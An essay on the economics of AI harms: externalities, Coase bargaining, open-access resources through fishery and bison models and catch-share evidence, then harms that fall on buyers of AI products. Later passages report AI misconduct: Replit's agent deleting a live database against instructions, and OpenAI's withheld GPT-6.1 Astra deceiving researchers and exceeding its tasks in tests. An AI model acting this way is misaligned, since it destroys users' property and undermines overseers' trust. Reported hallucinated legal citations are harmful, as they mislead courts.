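# Which AI harms markets correct and which have no price feedback

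## What has to happen for a market to correct a harm

The company that could prevent a harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system does not always pay for that harm. Economists developed ideas about such costs long before AI, mostly by studying factory smoke and fishing grounds. The main one is that people in a market tend to reduce a harm when its cost falls on someone who can reduce it. Price feedback is a change in what someone pays, earns or owns that results from a harm and gives them a reason to reduce it.

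Suppose a firm pays for a chatbot to answer questions about its products, and the chatbot gets the answers wrong. The firm notices and asks for its money back or moves to a competitor, and the supplier loses income until it improves the chatbot. Now suppose website owners publish millions of machine-written pages to earn advertising money, and everyone who uses a search engine spends a few more seconds finding a page worth reading. The total lost time may be worth far more than the chatbot customer's loss. But the searchers have no contract with the publishers and cannot identify them, and slower searching does not reduce the publishers' income. The search engine has some reason to filter the pages, since it could lose users.

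Public argument about AI often fails to distinguish these cases. Daniel Solove, a law professor, writes on his company's blog, TeachPrivacy, that AI is in practice "a major tax on society". He counts higher utility bills, scraped personal data, displaced workers and journals swamped with generated submissions, and he wants AI companies to bear the costs. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, list eight kinds of AI harm that may call for a tax or other public action. AI companies already bear much more of the cost of some of these harms than of others. They pay for the electricity they use, for example, but not for the time journal editors lose to generated submissions.

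### Charging for the harm, or bargaining over it

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it. The searchers' lost seconds are an externality, but the chatbot customer's loss is not, because the customer is a party to the sale and can respond through it.

The classic account of this idea is Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare*, published a century ago. Pigou, an English economist, describes a person A who provides a paid service to B and also helps or harms outsiders. A cannot charge the outsiders for the help or be made to compensate them for the harm. One of his examples was factory smoke, which damaged buildings and vegetables and made townspeople spend more on washing and artificial light. The factory owner bore none of these costs and so had little reason to prevent the smoke. Pigou saw that a landlord and a tenant who harm each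 other can write a better lease, but that no contract between A and B will protect people outside it. He proposed that the state tax the harmful activity, much as Britain then taxed petrol and motor cars and spent the money on roads.

He also ruled out losses that come only through market prices. When electric light takes customers from a gas works, the gas owners lose, but buyers gain as much from the lower price. Economists now call such an effect a pecuniary externality. It can ruin people, and that may be a good reason to help them, but it is not in itself evidence of economic waste.

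In the modern version of Pigou's remedy, the tax on each extra unit of an activity equals the harm that unit does to others. Somebody has to estimate that harm, and a tax set too low leaves part of it unpriced, as Faivre and Cen point out. Pigou himself doubted whether politicians would calculate the harm correctly, according to Knowledge Problem's *Pigou As Public Choice Economist, Not a Pigouvian*. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a regulator who also cannot observe how dangerous AI developers believe their own systems to be, and they find that a tax does not produce the best outcome when those beliefs differ. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a controlled trial, then use the trial's results to allow or withdraw the system.

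In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase challenged the framing of harm as one-sided. He discussed an English case of 1879 in which a confectioner's machinery disturbed the doctor next door. The confectioner had used one of his mortars for more than sixty years before the doctor built a consulting room at the end of his own garden. Protecting the doctor would hurt the confectioner, so Coase argued that the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

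He then argued that the two neighbours could find that outcome by themselves. To use invented numbers, suppose quiet is worth £300 a year to the doctor and the machinery is worth £200 a year to the confectioner. If the doctor has the right to quiet, the confectioner cannot offer enough to buy it, and the machinery stops. If the confectioner has the right to make noise, the doctor pays him between £200 and £300 a year, and the machinery still stops. The court's ruling affects whether the doctor has to pay for quiet, but not whether the noise continues.

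This holds only if bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find the other party, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Two neighbours can manage that, but the many people affected by smoke over a whole town probably cannot. Coase accepted that government regulation might do better in such cases, though he warned that regulation has costs too and that doing nothing is sometimes cheapest.

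Some lawyers reject this way of thinking. *Is Climate Change an Externality?*, by Condon, discusses the political theorist Alyssa Battistoni's argument that social costs reflect a struggle between groups with unequal power, and that picturing two equals striking a bargain hides this. Condon adds that the US Clean Air Act directs regulators to protect public health, regardless of what amount of pollution is efficient. The objection is fair. An analysis of price feedback can predict whether financial pressure will lead a company to reduce a harm, but it can't settle whether the company had any right to cause it. For discrimination or loss of privacy, that second question may matter more.

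### Resources without an owner

Bargaining also needs someone entitled to bargain, and many things AI affects have no owner. Ostrom's Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), sorts goods by how hard it is to exclude people and by how much one person's use reduces what is left for others. A public good, such as a weather forecast, is hard to exclude people from, and one person's use does not reduce it. A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or an underground water basin, is just as hard to exclude people from, but use depletes it.

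A resource is open access when anyone may use it and nobody can exclude others or charge them. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, distinguish open access from private, state and communal property, and stress that a shared resource can fall under any of the four. Lobster-fishing communities in Maine, for instance, keep outsiders off their grounds. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, trace much of the confusion between shared resources and open access to the biologist Garrett Hardin, whose 1968 essay described a pasture "open to all" as though every shared pasture were like that. The difference matters because users who can exclude and charge others have a way to stop the overuse that open access encourages.

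The machine-written web pages involve both kinds of good. Reading a page does not use it up, and Ostrom lists knowledge among the public goods. But readers' attention and the top search results are scarce, and anyone may compete for them. *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI* (2025) models such a market mathematically. In the model, producers of poor content ignore the damage they do to readers and to public trust. Readers check too little, because someone who checks a claim helps others and receives nothing for it. The platform between producers and readers has different aims from the public's. These results follow from the model's assumptions, so they explain how the damage could arise but do not measure its size.

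### Five questions

Whether a market will correct a particular harm comes down to five questions:

1. Does the harm show up in something a person pays, earns or owns?
2. Can anyone trace it to its source?
3. Does the cost return to that source?
4. Does the source gain by reducing the harm?
5. Does correction come before the loss is irreversible?

The costs of smoke showed up in household budgets, but lost time often isn't recorded in anyone's accounts, and neither is a reader's declining confidence in what they read.

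Harm from AI is harder to trace to its source than smoke from a chimney. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a company whose software draws a wrong conclusion about someone, who then suffers the consequences "and may never learn why". The same problem arises on a larger scale with false text and images, whose harms Faivre and Cen find hard to attribute to particular outputs or platforms.

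Even when the origin of a harm is known, the wrong company may pay for it. One firm may collect the training data for an AI model, another may train the model, and a third may sell the product. If the seller pays for a harm caused by careless data collection, the collector pays nothing and has only an indirect incentive to be more careful.

A cost can also fall on the right company without changing its behavior much. Faivre and Cen observe that a tax on profits from generative AI could raise money for artists while doing little to alter how companies gather artists' work. A company would owe the same tax whichever data it used. A tax on each unit of electricity does give the company a reason to change, because it pays less when it uses less.

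Timing matters most where nobody can undo the damage. A person whose medical records have leaked cannot make them private again, and a developer cannot recall a powerful model once strangers have copied it. Feedback can still work in these cases, but only if a company foresees the harm and expects to pay damages, which may lead it to take care in advance.

### An example with numbers

Suppose an AI system causes $20,000 of harm a month, and its supplier could end all of it for $12,000 a month. The fix would produce a net gain of $8,000 a month across everyone affected, including the supplier. Whether the supplier pays for it depends on how much of the $20,000 the supplier itself loses.

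Suppose a system makes 100 errors a month, each costing a customer $200, and a fix would cost the supplier $12,000 a month. If every customer makes the supplier pay, the supplier loses $20,000 a month without the fix, so it fixes the system. If customers can trace only half of the errors, the supplier pays out $10,000 a month. The fix would then cost $2,000 more than it saves, so the errors continue and harm customers as much as before. The supplier has a reason to act only when the share of the harm it pays for is greater than the cost of the fix divided by the total harm, here 12,000/20,000, or 60 per cent. Real suppliers can usually buy partial fixes, so their response changes more gradually as that share rises.

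Finally, the same $20,000 harm could be spread over a million people, at two cents each. Nobody would complain about two cents. Coase's bargain would also fail. Together they could pay the supplier $12,000 for the fix and gain $8,000, but finding, persuading and billing each person would cost more than the eight-tenths of a cent that person gained. Anyone who refused to pay would still benefit, because the fix is a public good. A government could tax the harm, but if it estimated the harm at $11,000, the supplier would pay the tax rather than spend $12,000 on the fix.

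There is also some reason to doubt the cost of the fix. If it were $25,000, paying compensation would be cheaper than ending the errors, and a well-functioning market would leave them in place. But such figures can change under pressure. Condon recalls that cutting car exhaust looked ruinously expensive until the threat of closure drove manufacturers to invent the catalytic converter.

### Purchase, liability and ownership

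Price feedback reaches a company through three channels. The simplest is purchase, where customers leave or pay less. Liability, a legal duty to pay for harm caused to another, can also protect people who bought nothing, if they can prove their case and the company can pay. Ownership works through the value of the damaged thing. Coase describes a landowner with a large tract who weighs how each use affects the others, because the landowner bears all the gains and losses. In Pigou's example, one occupier preserves game and the rabbits overrun the land next door. The neighbour normally has no remedy, but if one of the two is the other's landlord, they can settle the damage through the rent. The state can use Pigou's tax to create a price where none of these channels has produced one.

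A harm can pass some of the five questions and fail others. Data centres' electricity use is metered, but utilities may, with a regulator's approval, charge households for capacity that data centres did not use. Even if a leak of personal data is easily traced to a company and the company pays heavily, the data stays public.

The open web often lacks the ownership that a market needs to correct a harm. A few months after the release of ChatGPT, Huang and Siddarth (2023) warned of harm to the "digital commons" in *Generative AI and the Digital Commons*. They use the term for the information that people share and add to online, such as Wikipedia, public software code and discussion forums, and the infrastructure beneath it. AI companies train their models on this material, and Huang and Siddarth feared that the models would add text and images of unknown quality to it faster than people can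 make their own. They also expected some people to stop visiting the original sites, and so stop contributing, and others to move their work to places that AI companies could not copy from. These are predictions, and Huang and Siddarth acknowledged that researchers had barely begun to study the effects.

Huang and Siddarth define a commons as something that use can deplete. This fits the web awkwardly, because copying an article leaves it intact, though it can make people less willing to write the next one. They doubted that existing property rights would protect that willingness. They thought US courts would probably treat most AI training as fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, and that stricter copyright could favour companies with large private collections of data. Paying individuals for their data would be difficult because much of the public web can't be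 traced to a particular person. It would also give contributors a claim to their own data without making anyone responsible for the quality of the whole.

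## Why open-access resources collapse when priced ones seldom do

Economists have long compared resources that somebody owns with resources that anyone may take, mostly using evidence from mines, farms, forests and fisheries. Krautkraemer (2005), in *Economics of Natural Resource Scarcity*, reviewed more than a century of this evidence and found that metals, fuels and food had mostly become less scarce, even though people used far more of them. Between 1870 and the late 1950s, for example, Americans' use of minerals grew about fortyfold, while the labour and capital used per unit fell by more than three-quarters. After inflation, copper cost a quarter less in 1995 than in 1960, and maize cost half as much.

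Almost all mineral prices rose in the 1970s, but they did not keep rising as many people expected. Companies learned to extract copper from poorer ore, replaced copper telephone lines with glass fibre and looked for new deposits. Krautkraemer treats this as the usual response to a high price. Buyers use less, and suppliers can profit by finding more of the material or inventing a substitute.

He reached the opposite conclusion about what he calls resource amenities, such as clean water, a stable climate and wildlife habitat. Hardly anyone buys or sells these, so no price rises as they become scarcer. He cites an international assessment from 2000 of how well the world's ecosystems were supplying services such as clean water and shoreline protection. Of the 24 combinations of ecosystem and service it covered, capacity was declining in 18 and increasing in only one. This evidence is rougher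 than a price series, because researchers have to judge scarcity from physical signs. Some amenities did improve. US air pollution, for example, fell because of environmental policy, not because anyone traded clean air.

Fish complicate the division between things people sell and things they do not. They have long had a market price, yet Krautkraemer reports an estimate that people had overfished three-quarters of the world's fisheries. A price on the catch was evidently not enough to protect the fish still in the sea.

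### What the price has to include

Krautkraemer gives a condition for using a resource efficiently:

P = C + λ

P is the price of one unit, such as a tonne of ore or fish, and C is the cost of extracting one more unit. λ (lambda) is the user cost, which is whatever people lose later because someone took the unit now. Mining ore now means people can't use it in future. Catching fish now removes the young they would have produced and makes the remaining fish harder to find.

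A mine owner has a reason to consider the future profit lost by selling ore today. Suppose a tonne of ore sells for $10 and costs $6 to dig out. The owner can make $4 by selling it today, but will leave it in the ground if they expect a later sale to bring a profit worth $5 in today's money. When many owners expect scarcity and hold back ore, the price rises before the ore runs out, which gives everyone else time to find a substitute.

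Under open access, a fisher who leaves a fish in the sea cannot expect to catch it next year, because someone else will probably catch it first. Fishers as a group still bear the user cost, but each one does best by treating λ as zero and fishing as long as P is above C. In a 1919 report on Alaska's salmon canneries, two US government biologists wrote that whatever fish one canner spared for spawning, "his competitors will thankfully accept and place in cans".

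Garrett Hardin's account of the tragedy of the commons became, according to Feeny and colleagues, the most widely accepted explanation for the overuse of shared resources. Hardin blamed individual freedom and a growing population in a world of fixed size, and he wanted coercive limits on demand. In *The Tragedy of 'The Tragedy of the Commons'*, Karpoff (2021) argues that the cause is the lack of exclusive rights, and that two people racing each other are enough to cause the problem. He wants someone to hold a right to the resource that others must respect. He adds that a resource can lose much of its value without physically running out, because the competitors spend so much on the race.

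### A fishery in numbers

The Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon developed the standard analysis of open-access resources after surveying Prince Edward Island's fishing industry in a government job in 1951. Lobster catches there had not risen for years, although many more people were fishing with many more traps (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024, *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*). In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), Gordon argued that most of what people called overfishing happened because the sea's resources "yield no economic rent", meaning that they earn nothing above the cost of using them. Three years later, the biologist Milner Schaefer combined Gordon's economics with a model of how fish populations grow.

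The combined model needs only two equations. The first gives the yearly growth of a fish stock of size S:

growth = rS(1 − S/K)

K is the largest stock the water can support, and r is the growth rate per fish when fish are few and food is plentiful. Total growth is slow in a small stock, because it has few parents, and in a very large one, because food runs short. It is fastest when the stock is half of K.

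The second equation gives the catch:

harvest = qES

E is fishing effort, which can be thought of as the number of boats working for a year. q is the share of the stock that one boat catches. Each boat costs c a year to run, including what its crew could have earned elsewhere, and fish sell at price p.

One boat therefore earns pqS a year. If that is more than c, new boats join, and if it is less, some leave. The fleet stops changing when pqS equals c, so the open-access stock is:

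S = c/(pq)

Under open access, boats keep entering until the cost of catching one more tonne, c/(qS), rises to the price. This is Krautkraemer's condition without the user cost.

A sole owner who keeps the stock steady catches only each year's growth. The owner's profit is the margin on each tonne times the growth, or (p − c/(qS)) × rS(1 − S/K). It is zero at the open-access stock, where there is no margin, and zero again at K, where there is no growth to catch. Between those points the profit traces a symmetrical curve, so it peaks exactly halfway:

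S = (K + c/(pq))/2

Suppose the water can support 1,000 tonnes of fish, the intrinsic growth rate r is 0.4 a year and each boat catches 1 per cent of the stock a year. Fish sell for $10,000 a tonne and a boat costs $20,000 a year to run. Under open access the stock settles at 200 tonnes. Thirty-two boats catch 64 tonnes a year, which they sell for $640,000, exactly what they cost to run. A sole owner would keep 600 tonnes in the water and use 16 boats to catch 96 tonnes a year. Sales of $960,000 less costs of $320,000 would leave $640,000 in rent.

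Half of that $640,000 loss in the open-access fishery pays for 16 extra boats, and the other half is the value of the 32 tonnes a year that the smaller stock cannot produce. In this model, the open-access fleet is twice the most profitable size whatever the numbers. *Bioeconomic Models*, part of a manual from the FAO, the United Nations' food agency, shows the same result.

Now suppose better engines and sonar make boats cheaper to run for the same catching power. The table shows the results at four cost levels, with everything else unchanged.

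| Yearly cost of a boat | Open-access stock (tonnes) | Open-access harvest (tonnes) | Open-access rent | Owner's stock (tonnes) | Owner's harvest (tonnes) | Owner's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 800 | 64 | $0 | 900 | 36 | $40,000 |
| $50,000 | 500 | 100 | $0 | 750 | 75 | $250,000 |
| $20,000 | 200 | 64 | $0 | 600 | 96 | $640,000 |
| $5,000 | 50 | 19 | $0 | 525 | 100 | $902,500 |

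When fishing is expensive, open access does little damage because few boats find it worthwhile. The first fall in cost increases the catch. Each further fall leaves fewer fish and a smaller harvest, until 38 boats are chasing 50 tonnes of fish. The same falls in cost steadily increase the owner's profit. A rise in the price of fish would have the same effect on the open-access stock as a fall in cost, because that stock depends only on c/(pq).

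Owners do not always conserve, though. The formula for the owner's stock assumes that income in ten years counts as much as income today, but an owner who could earn interest would sell some of the fish and invest the money. The owner reduces the stock until the extra yearly rent from leaving one more tonne in the water equals the interest on the profit from selling it, according to *Bioeconomic equilibriums*, an online explanation of the model. An interest rate of 5 per cent would lower the owner's stock from 600 tonnes to about 560. A more impatient owner would keep a smaller stock, closer to the open-access level of 200 tonnes.

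The model also makes open access look safer than it may be. In it, boats stop coming before the last fish is gone, because rare fish cost too much to find. FAO warns that this protects the stock only if enough fish remain to reproduce. The model also assumes a constant price and a stock that responds at once to fishing. Real fleets react late, so boats keep arriving after the fishery is no longer profitable.

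### The bison and the cattle

The killing of the North American bison came close to the model's worst case. After the American Civil War, 10 to 15 million bison lived on the Great Plains, and hunters killed nearly all of them in little more than ten years. Clearing the land east of the Mississippi had taken settlers more than a century. By the late 1880s, fewer than 100 wild bison remained in the Great Plains states.

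Taylor (2011), in *Buffalo Hunt*, attributes the speed of the bison slaughter to three conditions acting together. Tanners in England and Germany learned around 1871 how to turn bison hides into useful leather. Anyone could hunt the animals without limit. The price of hides hardly responded to the number of bison killed, because bison hides competed with cattle hides worldwide. Taylor estimates that bison hides made up only 3 to 4 per cent of world hide exports in 1875, the peak year.

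The price of bison hides did not fall far enough during the glut to send some hunters home, or rise when bison became scarce, as it would have in a small local market. By Taylor's estimates, a hunter received about $2.80 for a hide in 1871 and about $2.40 in 1881, when few bison were left. A higher price might have prompted someone to protect the remaining herds. A good crew of four could bring in $4,500 a month before expenses, compared with about $200 between them in other work.

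Ranchers sold cattle hides in the same market as bison hides, yet by Taylor's figures the number of cattle in the United States grew from about 25 million in 1867 to over 55 million in the late 1880s. Taylor does not dwell on this comparison, and it is not a clean experiment, because cattle are easier to fence and handle than bison, which is partly why people could own them. But demand for leather cannot by itself explain why cattle multiplied while bison nearly vanished.

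Nobody recorded the number of bison killed, and American trade statistics did not list bison hides separately, so Taylor had to estimate it. He divided the value of all US hide exports by the price of a hide to get the number exported, then subtracted the cattle hides. To estimate those, he used an economic model of how many cattle Americans slaughtered each year. He assumed that every hide exported in 1870, before the new tanning process, and in 1886, after the hunt had ended, came from cattle. That gave export rates of 1 per cent and 1.7 per cent of slaughtered cattle, and he assumed the rate rose steadily between those years. The remaining hides came to almost six million. Allowing for waste, he estimated that hunters killed nearly nine million bison.

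He checked the result against other countries' import records. Britain and France could tan bison hides, but he found no evidence that Canada could, so he used Canada as a comparison. During the slaughter of the southern herd, from 1872 to 1879, the US share of British and French raw hide imports rose by almost 5 percentage points from close to zero. A general rise in European demand would have increased imports from every country and left the US share about the same. A boom in American cattle should have affected Canada's imports too. The slaughter of the smaller northern herd had no statistically significant effect in the import data.

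Taylor calls his case "largely circumstantial". Some historians instead blame the US Army, whose generals thought the loss of the bison would weaken Native resistance. Others blame the railways, although trains had reached bison country several years before the slaughter began. The Canadian herd does not fit Taylor's argument well, because Native and Métis hunters destroyed it by 1879 without a large trade in hides for leather. His evidence makes foreign demand a convincing explanation for the pace of killing in the south, but a less certain one elsewhere.

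All these accounts involve open access, since no one could stop the hunters. The government knew how to limit a hunt, and it capped the killing of fur seals on Alaska's Pribilof Islands at 100,000 a year. Congress passed a bill in 1874 to restrict bison hunting, but President Grant let it lapse unsigned. Meanwhile, a few ranchers caught live bison and bred them as private property, and Taylor thinks these herds probably saved the animal from extinction.

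### Giving fishers a share

Some governments have tried to give fishers the incentives of an owner. Under an individual transferable quota, scientists set the total catch for the year, and each quota holder can catch a fixed share of it or sell that share. If the stock grows, the allowed catch grows too and the share becomes more valuable, so a fisher can gain by supporting a lower catch this year. Without such shares, fishers race to catch as much as they can, even under a strict total limit, and lobby for a higher limit next year.

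*Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello and colleagues, 2008) is the largest test of this idea. It covers 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, only 121 of which had adopted transferable quotas by the end. A fishery was classed as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10 per cent of its highest catch up to then. About 27 per cent of the world's fisheries met that definition in 2003, but the rate among those with quotas was about half that of the rest.

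Governments might have introduced quotas mainly in fisheries that were already healthier or better run, and adoption was concentrated in a few places, including Alaska, Iceland, New Zealand and Australia. To address this, Costello and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the ecosystems or types of fish in which some fishery had quotas, matched each quota fishery with similar ones that lacked quotas, and compared fisheries with themselves before and after quotas began.

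In a simple comparison, quota fisheries were 13.7 percentage points less likely to have collapsed than other fisheries. When the researchers matched them with similar fisheries, the difference fell to about 7 points. Each additional year under quotas lowered the risk by roughly half a point, about as much as it rose each year in other fisheries. The researchers calculated that if every fishery had switched to quotas in 1970, only 9 per cent would have been in collapse in 2003.

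That last figure is a thought experiment that extends results from 121 fisheries to thousands of very different ones. The measure of collapse is also imperfect, because a small catch can mean either that few fish are left or that a regulator is protecting a recovering stock. Costello and colleagues used catches because no worldwide record of fish stocks existed, and they thought this was more likely to understate the benefit of quotas than exaggerate it. They also warned against endorsing quotas everywhere.

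A transferable quota combines a limit on the total catch with an individual right to part of it. Many of the comparison fisheries may have had no enforced limit, so some of the benefit could come from the limit rather than from ownership. The study is good evidence that the two together help, but weaker evidence that the property right is responsible.

### When scarcity brings its own rules

If a resource becomes valuable enough, people may create property rights over it. In an example from the economist Harold Demsetz, the fur trade made beavers valuable in early Quebec, and people established property rights over hunting grounds. Bison also became valuable, but no such rights emerged before the herds collapsed.

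*Trade, Tragedy, and the Commons* (Copeland and Taylor, 2009) offers a mathematical explanation of why the outcome differs. In its model, a government tells each harvester how much time to spend harvesting. Some cheat, and those caught lose the right to harvest. Harvesters obey only if that right is worth keeping, so the government cannot cut the permitted time too far. The lowest limit it can enforce depends on how likely it is to catch cheats and how much harvesters care about the future.

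Suppose the government catches cheats at a rate of 20 per cent a year and harvesters discount the future, including the chance that they will die, at 5 per cent a year. Enforcement power in the model is then (20 + 5)/5 = 5, so the government must let people harvest for at least one-fifth of their time. Suppose also that if everyone harvested full time, their effort would be three times what is needed to wipe out the resource. One-fifth of that is 0.6 times the fatal level, so the government can protect the resource if the price is high enough. If new equipment then doubles what each harvester can take, the figure rises to 1.2 and protection fails. To get back to 0.6, the government would have to catch cheats at a rate of 45 per cent a year.

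Copeland and Taylor name three kinds of economy after scholars of the subject. A Hardin economy cannot restrain its harvesters however high the resource's price, so competition always removes the rent. An Ostrom economy gains some control once the resource is valuable, but never the ideal amount. A Clark economy, named after the mathematician Colin Clark, can achieve ideal control if the price is high enough.

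At low prices, all three behave as if they had open access. A cheap resource earns a rent only when it is so abundant that harvesting takes very little effort, and the government cannot hold everyone to so little effort. A rising price can therefore rescue a resource in one country and destroy it in another.

Two shellfish off Canada's Pacific coast show the difference that enforcement makes. In the late 1970s, export demand and better equipment put pressure on both abalone and geoduck, a large clam, and the authorities introduced individual quotas for each. Abalone live in shallow water in remote places, where poachers could reach them easily and inspectors could not watch everyone. That fishery collapsed and closed in 1990. The geoduck fishery has done well. Its divers use air hoses and high-pressure water jets, which are harder to hide, and the industry paid for much of the monitoring.

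The enforcer can be a community rather than a government. Copeland and Taylor draw on case studies by Elinor Ostrom and others of communities that manage fisheries, forests, underground water and grazing land. These communities typically punish each repeat offence more severely and exclude people from the resource only as a last resort. The cases show that communities, as well as private owners and the state, can prevent overuse, but not how often they succeed, because researchers did not choose the cases at random.

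Community rules also depend on keeping outsiders away. In one explanation Taylor discusses, the bison declined because pressure from settlers and the army made it impossible for Native peoples to keep managing the herds in common.

### How the web differs from a fishery

The comparison with information has limits, because copying an article leaves it intact. In the model, a crawler (a program that copies web pages automatically) does not reduce S. Any depletion must involve something that use does reduce.

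Readers' attention is an open-access resource, and Gordon's argument about rent applies to it quite well. Suppose that the pages on some topic split $1,000 a month in advertising evenly, and that each page costs $10 a month to produce. Publishers add pages until there are 100 and nobody makes a profit. If software cuts the cost to $1, they add pages until there are 1,000. Publishers still make no profit, and readers have ten times as many pages to search through.

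The biological half of the model does not apply to attention, because people have a fresh supply of hours every day. Overuse of attention is more like congestion than depletion, and it could clear quickly if the extra pages disappeared. Copeland and Taylor's point about low prices may be more relevant, since each reader loses only a few seconds, which are hardly worth protecting.

The income that pays for new writing can also fall. If people read a copy or a summary and never visit the original site, the site may earn less and publish less. Its archive then grows more slowly but doesn't shrink, which makes the harm harder to see. Karpoff's distinction between lost value and physical exhaustion therefore matters more here than in fisheries. A site with 1,000 articles that used to add 100 a year and now adds 50 still has a growing archive. A page count would show no depletion, even as more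 of the archive went out of date.

Much of the web's most useful material comes from unpaid volunteers. Their willingness to contribute is a resource that can shrink if they think that others are exploiting their work or that nobody will read it. This willingness isn't traded in any market, so a decline would not show up in anyone's income, and a regulator could not allocate it through quotas. Huang and Siddarth fear such a decline, in which people would stop contributing to the digital commons.

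Charging for access can save a fishery by keeping out surplus boats, which saves both money and fish. On the web, however, a price high enough to pay for new articles will also turn away some people who could have read the old ones, and keeping them out saves almost nothing.

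## Harms that fall on the buyer of an AI product

Companies that buy AI products know who sold them and can stop paying if the products fail, which readers of the open web cannot do. Three channels can make a company bear the cost of a harm it causes, and purchase is the only one that requires neither a court nor an owner of the damaged thing.

### How a failure costs the supplier money

Complaints and lost sales give a supplier a reason to fix its product, but only if buyers can judge its quality and have a real alternative. The person who chooses the product must also be the one who bears the losses when it goes wrong.

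When customers leave because of a fault, the supplier's loss depends on what they were paying rather than on how badly they were hurt. Suppose 1,000 customers each pay $50 a month for a product with a serious fault. Half of them notice the fault, and half of those can switch to something else. If those 250 customers leave, the supplier loses $12,500 a month in sales, whether the fault cost each of them $100 or $10,000. The prospect of losing sales therefore gives a supplier too little reason, on its own, to prevent failures that are rare but very expensive for customers.

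In July 2025, Replit's coding agent, a program that writes and runs software with little supervision, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, after he had told it to change nothing. Lemkin posted about it publicly and later recovered the data. Within days, Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate customers' live databases from their development copies. The damage was obvious, other companies sold similar agents, and Lemkin had chosen the product himself. Because one customer's subscription can't have mattered much to Replit, the company was probably responding to the other customers who had read his posts.

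The loss can also reach the seller as a refund. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that the consultancy Deloitte agreed to partly refund the Australian government for a report that cost 440,000 Australian dollars. Deloitte admitted using generative AI to help produce the report, which contained several errors. An outside academic, not the government, noticed that some of the cited works did not exist. The refund came from Deloitte, which was only a customer of the company whose model it had used.

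Eight months later, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) described similar errors in a publication by KPMG, one of Deloitte's main rivals. A refund gives the firm that pays it a good reason to check its work, but it may not lead other firms to check theirs.

### Whether AI products are becoming more reliable

In at least one demanding field, Thai law, the best models now rarely cite laws that don't exist. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) gave 33 models questions drawn from Thai court decisions and checked the laws they cited. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections of law it cited, and Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940. GLM 5.3 Flash, which anyone can download, invented 14.9 per cent of the sections it cited.

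Progress has been less steady in products that people use for free. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight models that had each been the default for ChatGPT's free users at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The researchers looked up more than 8,000 of the resulting citations in legal databases and counted a citation as invented if the case did not exist or if its name and reference belonged to different cases.

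The early GPT-3.5 models invented about 25 per cent of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23 per cent with a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1. Part of that rise may have occurred because later models gave more citations per document and chose more obscure cases than GPT-3.5, which mostly named famous ones.

If customers' money drives reliability, a supplier has less reason to improve a free product than a paid one. The rise fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because Liu and colleagues did not test paid versions with the same requests. In a later summary of the work, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson propose that suppliers switch free users to a more advanced model when those users ask an important legal question. That would cost the supplier money and bring in no subscription.

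Companies that sell research tools to lawyers have advertised reliability from the start. LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* compares old and new versions of these companies' web pages. "Hallucination" is the industry's word for content that a model invents. In 2024 LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and Casetext had promised that its assistant did not make up facts. A Stanford University team then tested several leading tools and found hallucination rates of 17 to 33 per cent, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

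LexisNexis later replaced "hallucination-free" with "trustworthy" in the title of the same page. Harvey, a newer competitor, had instead published its own error rate. The tools have improved a great deal since the Stanford test, so its figures are out of date. But the episode suggests that sellers expected lawyers to pay for accuracy, and that an independent test made the sellers' boldest claims hard to maintain.

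It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from customer pressure. A model that reasons better will usually make fewer mistakes, so a company trying to build the most capable model would also produce a more reliable one even if nobody complained. Companies also have reason to improve reliability because of bad publicity, fear of lawsuits and their own safety rules.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra shows the difficulty. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the model had fallen slightly short on safety. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told Reuters that it had fallen short in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that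 in those internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help.

Even a company concerned only about sales would have had good reason to withhold this model, because few businesses want an agent that deceives them and uses their software without permission. Waiting also cost OpenAI fairly little, since it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and brought out GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A model that customers liked and that endangered only other people would be a better test of the safety policy, because withholding it would reduce sales without protecting any customers.

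### Invented cases in court

Court filings provide a longer record of what happens when errors cost the user money. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, has since built a public list of such incidents, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it omits fakes that no judge noticed.

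The early fines did not stop the increase. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 4 American entries involving a lawyer in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 12 October.

However, the number of new cases of hallucinations in legal filings has fallen during 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 23 November 2026) reports that Charlotin's worldwide count fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. These newer figures suggest that the problem has begun to correct itself, although Liu and colleagues described it in June as "not yet self-correcting".

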